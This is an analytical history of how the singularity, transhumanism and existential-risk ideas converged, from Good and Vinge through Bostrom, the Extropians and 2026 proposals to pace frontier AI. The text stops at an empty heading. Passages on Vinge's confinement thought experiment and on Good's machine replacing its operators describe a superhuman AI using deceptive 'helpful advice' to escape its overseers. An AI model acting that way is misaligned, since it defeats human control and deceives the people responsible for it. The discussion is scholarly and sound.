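# The Singularity, Transhumanism and AI Catastrophe: How Three Discussions Became One Field

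## What do "singularity", "transhumanism" and "existential risk" mean?

The technological singularity, transhumanism and existential risk are ideas about humanity's long-term future. The singularity, in its most common sense, is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and earlier models of the future no longer work. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits, including those on lifespan and intelligence. An existential risk is a danger that could end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

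From the late 1980s, a small circle of writers, engineers and philosophers discussed these subjects together. Participants, some of whom joined later, included the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson, the novelist David Brin, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. Part of today's AI safety research grew out of their discussion. The ideas are older than the circle, but for decades people mostly discussed them separately.

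### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving in the ordinary way, as 1/x does at x = 0, where it has no value. Fast growth alone does not produce one, since a quantity that doubles every year still has a finite value at every date. But a quantity proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present time and T is a fixed future date, does have a singularity at T, because it passes every finite limit before then.

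The word "singularity" entered the discussion of human history through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing and his friend for some 25 years. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gave no date for the conversation, and his wording leaves open which of the two men chose the term. The passage directly follows another of von Neumann's worries, that later generations might stop valuing abstract science, and does not mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, noted that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge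 considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

Von Neumann had a theory of machines that build better machines, but Ulam did not connect it with this remark. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, includes extracts from von Neumann's 1948 and 1949 lectures on automata, or self-operating machines. Von Neumann held that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can produce only simpler automata. Above that level, it can copy itself or even produce something more complex, and the process can become "explosive".

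The full argument came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. (Later writers speak of superintelligence.)
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
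3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

The second and third steps follow almost directly from the definition. The fourth does not, because improvement could be slow or could stop if each new machine were only slightly better than the last, or much harder to design. In 1965 Good called the explosion unquestionable, but he had been more careful in an earlier version of the argument. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and he wondered whether a very large brain, real or artificial, would run into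 problems of organisation that it could not overcome. He still thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

Good also described how people might build the first ultraintelligent machine. In the 1962 essay, he argued that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, one could then build the equivalent of a human baby, and with a small percentage more, a baby Newton. Its makers would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. B. V. Bowden had objected on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless, since there was an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good replied that if a machine could reach the ordinary human level, doubling the cost would probably take it to ultraintelligence. He also answered the worry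 that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, saying it could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own ability to improve itself.

The proviso about docility is strange, because people would depend on the machine's cooperation to learn how to control it. Good was aware of the difficulty. In a 1959 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Turing had mentioned a cruder safeguard in 1951, turning off the power at strategic moments, though he expected the species to feel "greatly humbled" all the same (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). By 1970 Good no longer trusted that safeguard, because a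 machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators and later replace them with robots.

He still wanted the machine built. His 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Another writer had put the economist J. M. Keynes's worth to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds, and he valued the machine at a million times that, or one "megakeynes". He added that the value could be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and three years later he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. Both predictions were wrong, but his sketch of the design was much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learns partly through positive and negative reinforcement and handles ordinary language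 with ease, which is a fair description of present language models. He also thought its parts might communicate by miniature radio.

### Transhumanism

The best-known early statement of transhumanism is *Transhumanism*, a 1957 essay by Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. He argued that evolution had become conscious of itself in human beings, who now determined its future course on Earth whether they wished to or not. He compared mankind to a man suddenly appointed managing director of the business of evolution. Huxley thought most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacities. His remedies did not involve computers; he listed the study of human nature, better education, techniques of spiritual development, more beautiful towns and a population policy that put quality before quantity. He summed up the aim as "man remaining man,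 but transcending himself".

The Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall used the word "transhumanism" in 1940, and the historians P. Harrison and J. Wolyniak have suggested that Huxley may have picked it up from him. Huxley is often credited with inventing the word, including in IEET's *OED adds "transhumanism"* (2008). The French article *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) traces his use of it to a lecture of 1951, not to 1927 as many accounts do.

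When the Oxford English Dictionary added "transhumanism" in 2008, it defined the word as a belief that the human race can evolve beyond its current limitations, especially through science and technology. The emphasis on technology owes more to later writers than to Huxley. One was the Iranian-American futurist FM-2030, formerly known as F. M. Esfandiary, who published *Are You a Transhuman?* in 1989. He used "transhuman" for people in transition towards a posthuman condition. A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans whose capacities far exceed those of present people. In 1990 the philosopher Max More, the leading figure among the optimistic and largely libertarian Extropians, defined transhumanism as the pursuit of intelligent life beyond its human form and limits by means of science and technology. Huxley, by contrast, had wanted man to remain man.

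### Uploading, nanotechnology and self-replication

Two hypothetical technologies made this larger ambition look like an engineering problem. The first is uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer by simulating their brain. Someone would have to scan the brain finely enough to record its neurons and their connections, then write and run a program that reproduces how each neuron responds to the others. If a mind depends on the pattern of activity and not on the living tissue, the program should think and remember as the original person did. It could run faster than a brain, and its operators could keep spare copies. Philosophers dispute whether it would be the same person or only a copy with that person's memories. Good had suggested that a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, might be enough to simulate a whole brain. But he wanted to build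 a thinking machine and did not discuss whether a person could survive in it.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which molecule-sized machines called assemblers would build objects atom by atom. Visible objects contain so many atoms that a single assembler would be far too slow, so assemblers would first have to replicate themselves. In Drexler's example, each copy takes a thousand seconds to make, and the copies make copies too. One assembler would become about 69 billion (2³⁶) after 36 doublings in ten hours. Within two days, their mass would exceed the Earth's if materials and energy held out.

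This arithmetic explains both the hope and the fear. Machines that multiply cheaply could make goods almost free and perhaps repair the cells of an ageing body. If they escaped and fed on living matter, they might consume the biosphere, an accident known as "gray goo". No one has built a self-replicating assembler. Drexler's book also dealt with AI. According to Vinge, Drexler expected superhuman machines in the near future and saw them as a threat to the human status quo, but believed people could confine them, physically or by rules, and use their results safely.

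### Existential risk

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) distinguishes stories about the end of the world, which are very old, from the idea of human extinction as a natural and final event, which is recent. In most religious accounts, humanity survives in some form, on Earth or in an afterlife. Scientists largely denied that any species could die out until the zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones found in Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Novelists took up the theme early. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague and other disasters leave one survivor. But scientists did not agree on anything that could kill everyone, apart from the slow running-down of the universe, until the second half of the twentieth century.

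Nuclear weapons changed this. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later it introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global destruction. The clock began at seven minutes to midnight and stood at two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They feared radioactive particles. By the early 1980s some researchers, including Richard Turco and Carl Sagan, considered smoke the greater danger. They argued that soot from firestorms could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. Turco named this condition nuclear winter.

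These scientists mostly studied one cause of disaster at a time, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for what such disasters have in common. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and intensity, meaning how badly. A risk is terminal if it kills its victims or irreversibly cripples their prospects, and endurable if they can recover or cope.

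| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The formal definition of existential risk covers any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of Bostrom's examples of extinction is the deliberate release of self-replicating nanobots that consume the biosphere. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might destroy the cities under attack, but it falls outside the definition because humanity as a whole could recover. Many writers now use the broader term "global catastrophic risk" for dangers of severe worldwide harm, including harm that humanity would survive.

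For Bostrom, whether something counts as a risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people were concerned that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists have since established that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who decided to go ahead could not rule out the disaster. On this view, a warning can be reasonable even if the disaster turns out to be impossible.

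The second half of the definition has caused some confusion. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that many writers use the term only for the extinction of the species. Bostrom's category also includes what he calls "crunches", in which human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, and futures in which posthumans appear but achieve only a narrow or dwindling part of what is valuable. In one respect, the category is also narrower than extinction. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, explained in a note quoted in the reference entry *existential risk* that "humanity" here does not mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*. The disappearance of the species need not be an existential disaster if worthy successors replace it.

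### Holding one idea without the others

A person can accept any one of these ideas and reject the other two. Turing expected superior machines but did not propose enhancing people in response. In another passage from 1951, quoted by Muehlhauser, he thought that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that the machines would probably take control at some stage. The novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen machine supremacy in 1863 and recommended destroying every machine. Huxley wanted human beings to transcend themselves but expected neither thinking machines nor the end of the species. Russell and Einstein feared extinction from weapons that already existed.

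Von Neumann thought about both a singularity and a catastrophe but did not connect them. Ulam recalled that after the Second World War, von Neumann wrongly considered another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate. He made his remark about a singularity in a different conversation. An intelligence explosion does not strictly require machines. Good wrote in 1962 that if computers reached a limit, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women.

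Bostrom's list of disasters, however, does depend on transhumanist values. If humanity lived on for a million years in peace and good health, but had permanently lost the ability to become anything more, that would be a "crunch", and so an existential disaster. Beard and Torres trace this judgement to transhumanism and to a form of utilitarianism in which more well-being is always better, including the well-being of additional people. Someone who shares neither view can still use the definition, but has to decide for themselves what humanity's potential consists of, and may conclude that only extinction and irreversible collapse belong on the list.

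## What did Vernor Vinge predict, and why did he expect danger?

Vernor Vinge worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview reproduced in *Singularity*, an entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short article in the magazine *Omni*, predicting that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared what lay beyond with the centre of a black hole. The problem had already come up in science fiction. He wrote that an author who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

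Ten years later, Vinge turned the idea into an argument, which he presented in March 1993 at a symposium whose sponsors included NASA's Lewis Research Center. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said he took the word "singularity" from physics as well as from mathematics. At a physical singularity the rules change, and what lies beyond is harder to know. He did not mean that any quantity would become infinite.

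### The argument of 1993

Vinge saw four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

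Vinge was more confident because he saw several routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and only one had to succeed. The first three depended on better computer hardware, which had improved very steadily for decades. Largely because of that trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty, so he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

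Predicting a date from hardware trends requires knowing how much computing power a mind needs, and in 1993 the estimates differed enormously. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which was close to Vinge's own range. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if this second minority was right, the singularity might never come. Engineers would fail to automate the design work needed for better hardware, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s.

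Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to speed up progress. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because they have to try things out in the world. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would run these mental trials faster still, and could use them to design an even more intelligent mind sooner. This gives a reason why Good's intelligence explosion would be fast. The argument holds best for problems that a mind can solve by simulation. Where nobody knows the relevant facts, someone still has to do the experiment, and faster thinking does not speed up an experiment that depends on cells growing. Vinge nevertheless expected the next century to bring developments that people had thought were a million years away. He guessed that the trigger would surprise even the researchers, who might think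 they were "just tweaking some parameters".

Vinge thought governments could not prevent the singularity by banning the work that led to it, even if all of them understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so he argued that a country that bans the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought people could still influence how the singularity began, since small things trigger even the largest avalanche, but he admitted that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

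### Why he expected danger

Calling something both unknowable and dangerous creates a tension. Vinge conceded that he had only analogies, and he relied on the rise of humankind among the animals. Good had hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge replied that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge thought the physical extinction of the human race was possible, but another outcome frightened him more. He expected that a world run by superhuman minds would still use minds of roughly human ability as components inside devices or larger minds, and that these might be the closest thing left to human beings. Some might only process signals, while others might be very like people, but so devoted to one task that they would be put in a mental hospital today.

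Vinge did not share Drexler's faith in confinement. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. One second for the masters is eleven and a half days for the prisoner. The prisoner could spend five years preparing "helpful advice" that would also set it free, while less than three minutes passed for the masters.

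Thinking faster does not let the prisoner exchange more data with its guards, however. If a guard takes one minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits almost two years in its own time, so it would learn about its guards slowly. The argument also assumes that the guards act on the prisoner's advice, which is reasonable, since people are unlikely to build such a machine and then ignore what it tells them.

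Vinge called this fast but otherwise human kind of mind "weak superhumanity". He thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own time. A mind with "strong superhumanity" would differ from a human one in kind as well as speed. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of experience. He added that rewiring the dog's mind first might give a different result. He thought most speculation about superintelligence dealt with the weak form, but that the strong form was the better guide to what would follow the singularity. The weak form would still be enough for the escape from the house.

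The alternative to confining the machine is to build rules into its mind, like the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competitors would then prefer the more dangerous version.

### Making people more intelligent

Vinge suggested that if superhuman machines were so hard to control, it might be better for people to become superhuman themselves. He called this intelligence amplification. Besides brain implants, it included every improvement in people's access to information, which he counted as a small amplification. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

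Vinge expected enhancing human minds to be easier than creating pure AI, which would require first working out what a mind is and then building one. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Many of his proposed projects were modest, such as chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer, and art programs that combined the machine's abilities with the artist's taste. He considered the internet the fastest-moving project and thought it might lead to the singularity first. He also proposed direct links to the brain. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. The optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but using it would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes.

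Intelligence amplification also seemed to offer some control. In his September 2005 talk, Vinge pointed out that thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without thinking about the singularity. Amplification might help them keep up as events accelerated. This might not slow the transition, but some thoughtful people would still be following it.

Vinge had hoped in 1993 to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but he reported that he had not. One informal reviewer of the paper pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also worried that millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly, even in a modern world where losers can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. He thought a mind designed from nothing might be gentler than one "based on fang and talon". His friend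 Mike Gannis later put the same objection more bluntly, saying that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

The objection is a good one, but it does not make machines the safer choice. A mind designed from scratch may not inherit human aggression, but it may not inherit human sympathy either, so its designers would have to supply that sympathy. Today's language models also do not fit Vinge's contrast well, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, some of it violent.

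By 2005 Vinge had two partial remedies. He wanted strong support for public research on amplification, because nobody could ban secret military work on it. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit, because humanity as a whole was already wiser than any individual. Both remedies would reduce the danger of a small elite, but they would not remove the evolved aggression.

### The best case

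Vinge then asked what people should want if they could arrange the singularity exactly as they liked. He answered that humans should become their own successors. Those who chose to remain as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Everyone could live for as long as the universe could be made to last. These are transhumanist hopes, and in 2013 the essay appeared in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology edited by Max More and Natasha Vita-More. Vinge partly shared these hopes. He remarked that in a universe of benevolent machine gods, one of his wishes might be to become one of them.

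But Vinge saw a problem with immortality. A mind that never grows cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would look more like a repeating loop of tape than a person. It would have to grow, and he doubted that a mind that had grown enough could feel much kinship with the person it used to be. It would be everything that person was and vastly more, so it might no longer be the person who had wanted to live that long.

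The difficulty grows if minds can exchange far more than speech allows. Vinge expected strongly superhuman beings to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem. Words like "I" and "you" would then lose their fixed meaning. He thought ordinary ideas of good and evil would not fit such a world, because they assume separate, unchanging minds with limited communication between them. From one angle, the best case looked to him "a lot like the worst case scenario". He still hoped that knowledge, memory and thought would survive, and that some kind of ethics would apply.

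Under Bostrom's later definition of catastrophe, the disappearance of the human species would not count as one if its successors were worthy. Vinge had already doubted whether the old standards of worth would apply to those successors.

### Does competition defeat every attempt to stop?

Vinge's argument depends largely on his claim about competition. In his view, competition explains both why bans would fail and why safe machines would lose out to unsafe ones. For a long time nobody could test this claim, because few people with any power over AI wanted to stop developing it.

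That changed in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, according to Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Yet ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed much the same obstacles as Vinge had: competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and a White House unwilling to lose the American lead over China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose that lead under a moratorium. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted him in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, alongside Chinese experts who saw the call to slow down as another way of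 containing China.

Vinge was right that fear alone does not stop the work. His stronger claim, that no agreement could stop it, depends on what the competitors want. Martin describes the companies as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But in a strict prisoner's dilemma that assurance would not help, because each company does best by racing even if it is certain the other will slow down. If a company would slow down once it was sure its rivals would too, it is not in a strict prisoner's dilemma, and there is more hope for an agreement because inspections could provide the assurance.

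Which of the two describes AI depends on what the competitors are trying to build. A somewhat better model is worth having whatever the others do, and here Vinge's reasoning is strong. A machine that nobody can control is worth much less, even to whoever builds it first. A government that believed this would have little reason to race to build such a machine, but it might still race through every step before that, and nobody knows exactly which step is the last.

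As ABC News reports Amodei's proposals, the easiest international agreement would ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have rival states test models before release, and the hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. One weakness of the comparison is that satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect a better training method.

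By early December most of this remained at the stage of proposals:

- Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sets out Amodei's five principles for legislation. They include outside evaluators working inside the companies and the speed limit on full recursive self-improvement.
- OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures. The main measure, how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, leaves out everything the model gains in the second.
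- The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported would meet by November.
- Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how this will work.

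No binding limit has failed, because no one has yet tried one. Martin notes a fatalism in the industry that closely resembles Vinge's belief that if people can invent a technology, sooner or later someone will. Many in the industry therefore ask for a slower pace rather than a halt. Vinge's argument was directed against prohibition and is a much weaker objection to delay.

### His dates, then and now

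The prediction in the abstract, read strictly, has failed because no superhuman intelligence had appeared by March 2023, thirty years after March 1993. The wider range, up to 2030, is still open.

Vinge reviewed the essay in 2003, and his *Technological Singularity* (2013) includes the notes he made. He still found the range reasonable, but thought he had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, which is that engineers might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never learn to organise it. He proposed a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under that law, each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount to software's effectiveness, so a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, adds only ten times that amount. He advised people to watch progress on large software projects and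 the use of biological models in massively parallel systems.

The second trend turned out to matter more. Artificial neural networks are a biological model of this kind, and developers train them where they would once have written rules. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a future in which programming would be "training/teaching" and software would waste huge amounts of computing power for reasons that nobody could easily trace. He asked whether anyone should trust such software with lives.

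The 2003 notes also distinguish a hard takeoff, which takes a few hundred hours, from a soft one, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. Vinge thought people could plan for a soft takeoff. His nightmare was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states, with all human judgement surrendered in the last few hours.

In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, on the possibility that he was wrong (Vinge, 2007). He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which large software projects fail one after another. Buyers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use well, manufacturers slow down, and hardware progress stops before reaching any physical limit. In 2040, old enthusiasts in retirement homes are still asking where the singularity is. Events have so far gone the other way. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure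 and equipment could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027.

Vinge thought a future without a singularity could also be dangerous. He sketched three versions: a return to nuclear confrontation, a long golden age, and a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age. As insurance, he recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth and research into longer lives, since people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to care about what happens then. He still considered the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome", but this phrase ranks it only among outcomes that people would survive and gives no probability of survival.

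The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects something close to Vinge's event within the range of dates he gave. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would be so unwilling to lose that it would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world. The second is an AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, which is closer to what Vinge meant.

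| Forecast | Event | Date | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 | Hardware trend |
| Vinge, 2003 | The same | The same range | The same, with more doubt about software |
| Vinge, 2007 | The same | None given | Comparison of scenarios |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Recent speed of AI research |
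| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |

The 2027 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Vinge thought this was almost inevitable, but Lifland and colleagues consider it a choice and call for a pause or a much slower pace.

If the 2026 forecast is right, Vinge's dates will have been very accurate, but his reasons will look weaker. He expected intelligence amplification to be easier than pure AI, while the 2026 forecast concerns machines alone. He also based his dates on hardware, whereas the newer ones rest mainly on evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, in particular METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

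The newer dates are also less stable than they look. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's earlier scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later they moved the forecasts sharply earlier, because research was speeding up at a rate that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance. In his April 2005 talk, Vinge had advised programmers never to accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated".

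## How did transhumanists bring the three subjects together?

When Vinge presented his essay in 1993, a movement interested in the same subjects already had a magazine, an institute and an email list. Two graduate students had started the movement, called the Extropians, in Los Angeles.

Max More, then called Max O'Connor, was studying at Oxford when he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, The Observer reported in 1995. Alcor is an American firm that offers cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He moved to California for a doctorate on personal identity. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he took his new surname because he "was going to get better at everything". In 1988 he and another student, Tom W. Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, founded the magazine *Extropy*. The title was their word for the opposite of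 entropy, by which they meant intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve.

### The organisations

| Organisation | Start | Founders | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and others | Preparing society for molecular nanotechnology |
| *Extropy* | 1988 | More and Bell | Transhumanist ideas and libertarian politics |
| Extropians mailing list | 1991 | Extropians, with More and Bell helping to run it | Everyday discussion |
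| Extropy Institute | 1992 | More and Bell | Conferences, publications and the list |
| World Transhumanist Association | 1998 | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce and others | A transhumanism open to more political views |

The first issue of *Extropy* had a print run of 50, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. More (2001), in *Extropy magazine*, put the later print run at about 4,000 and recalled that, before the Web, the magazine was the main way like-minded people found one another.

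Accounts disagree about when the Institute began. Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report* gives 1990, with conferences from 1992, while IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* gives 1992, with a first conference in 1994. The magazine supports the second account. More announced the launch in issue 9, according to the index in Reboil's *Extropy*. That issue came between issue 8, which a reader dated to winter 1991–92 in *Re: Wanted: Extropia Article* (1998), and issue 10, whose contents Neural's *Extropy n.2* dates to 1993. The Institute's own list of conferences, in *Support our future*, also starts in 1994.

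People moved easily between these groups. Drexler spoke at the first Extropian conference, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the main address at the second. In May 1998, More explained how the Extropians list would divide in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, then left the same morning for a Foresight Institute meeting. *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), a history by the political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, credits the Extropians with uniting transhumanists who had previously organised around single issues such as space exploration, cryonics or nanotechnology.

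### What the archive can confirm

The list's early years are hard to study because subscribers had agreed to keep their messages private and the public archive begins only in 1996. For the first half of the 1990s, historians rely mostly on the magazine and people's memories. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then a young member, thought the early messages had been lost and compared this to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More, who had kept nearly all of them, told him to relax in *Re: Nextropians*.

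Some of those memories have become exaggerated over time. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes a list of about 100 people that included Moravec, Drexler, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, three pioneers of cryptocurrency and the founder of WikiLeaks, and likens it to ancient Athens. But the same article dates Bostrom's arrival to 1996, five years after the list began, so these members did not all join at the same time. It also dates *Extropy* a year too late.

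The surviving figures suggest that activity on the Extropians mailing list was fairly ordinary. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, Wilson (1994) forwarded figures for one quiet week in which 21 people posted 24 messages. The list could be much busier. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covers about 256,000 messages over 20 years, an average of 35 a day.

In *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), a former list administrator goes further and treats Bitcoin, prediction markets, the rationalist movement and work on general AI as products of the Extropians' shared assumptions. The magazine's contributors did discuss several of these subjects early. Hal Finney wrote about electronic cash in issue 10, Nick Szabo about smart contracts in issue 16 and Hanson about betting on ideas in issue 8. These articles do not show that the later inventions depended on the group, and the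 administrator presents his own current project as part of the same lineage.

### From cryonics to robots

A person could come to the Extropians for one subject and have practical reasons to take up the others. The clearest record of this is the group's list of frequently asked questions, parts of which survive in Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*. David Krieger wrote the answers on cryonics, nanotechnology and uploading. Together they make a chain:

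1. Freezing cracks the tissue, but the pieces appear to fit together like a jigsaw. Machines able to work on single molecules might therefore repair the damage, and also whatever killed the patient.
2. The same machines could repair living cells and so end ageing.
3. They could also record the connections in a brain and supply computers powerful enough to simulate it, which would allow uploading.
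4. The uploaded mind could think hundreds or thousands of times faster than before.

Other contributors continued from computers to the singularity, for which the most common guess was about 2035.

Members' conversations followed the same pattern. In *Re: cryonics for all who attended the Conference*, More (1999) quoted a member named Spike Jones, who disliked the idea of cryonics and would try almost anything to live long enough to upload without it. When Jones told Drexler this, Drexler pointed out that the only other options then were cremation and being eaten by microbes. Jones came to accept cryonics.

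Moravec brought the end of the human species into the discussion in his main address to the first conference, in 1994, when he described how robots would inevitably supersede human beings. He meant this as more than a warning. In a passage that Philosophy for Life quotes, he wrote that human culture could continue in machines that build and improve themselves, and that "our DNA will find itself out of a job". His audience hoped to live forever, and uploading seemed to offer them a way to outlast their species, since people who became machines could be among its successors.

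### The shared premises

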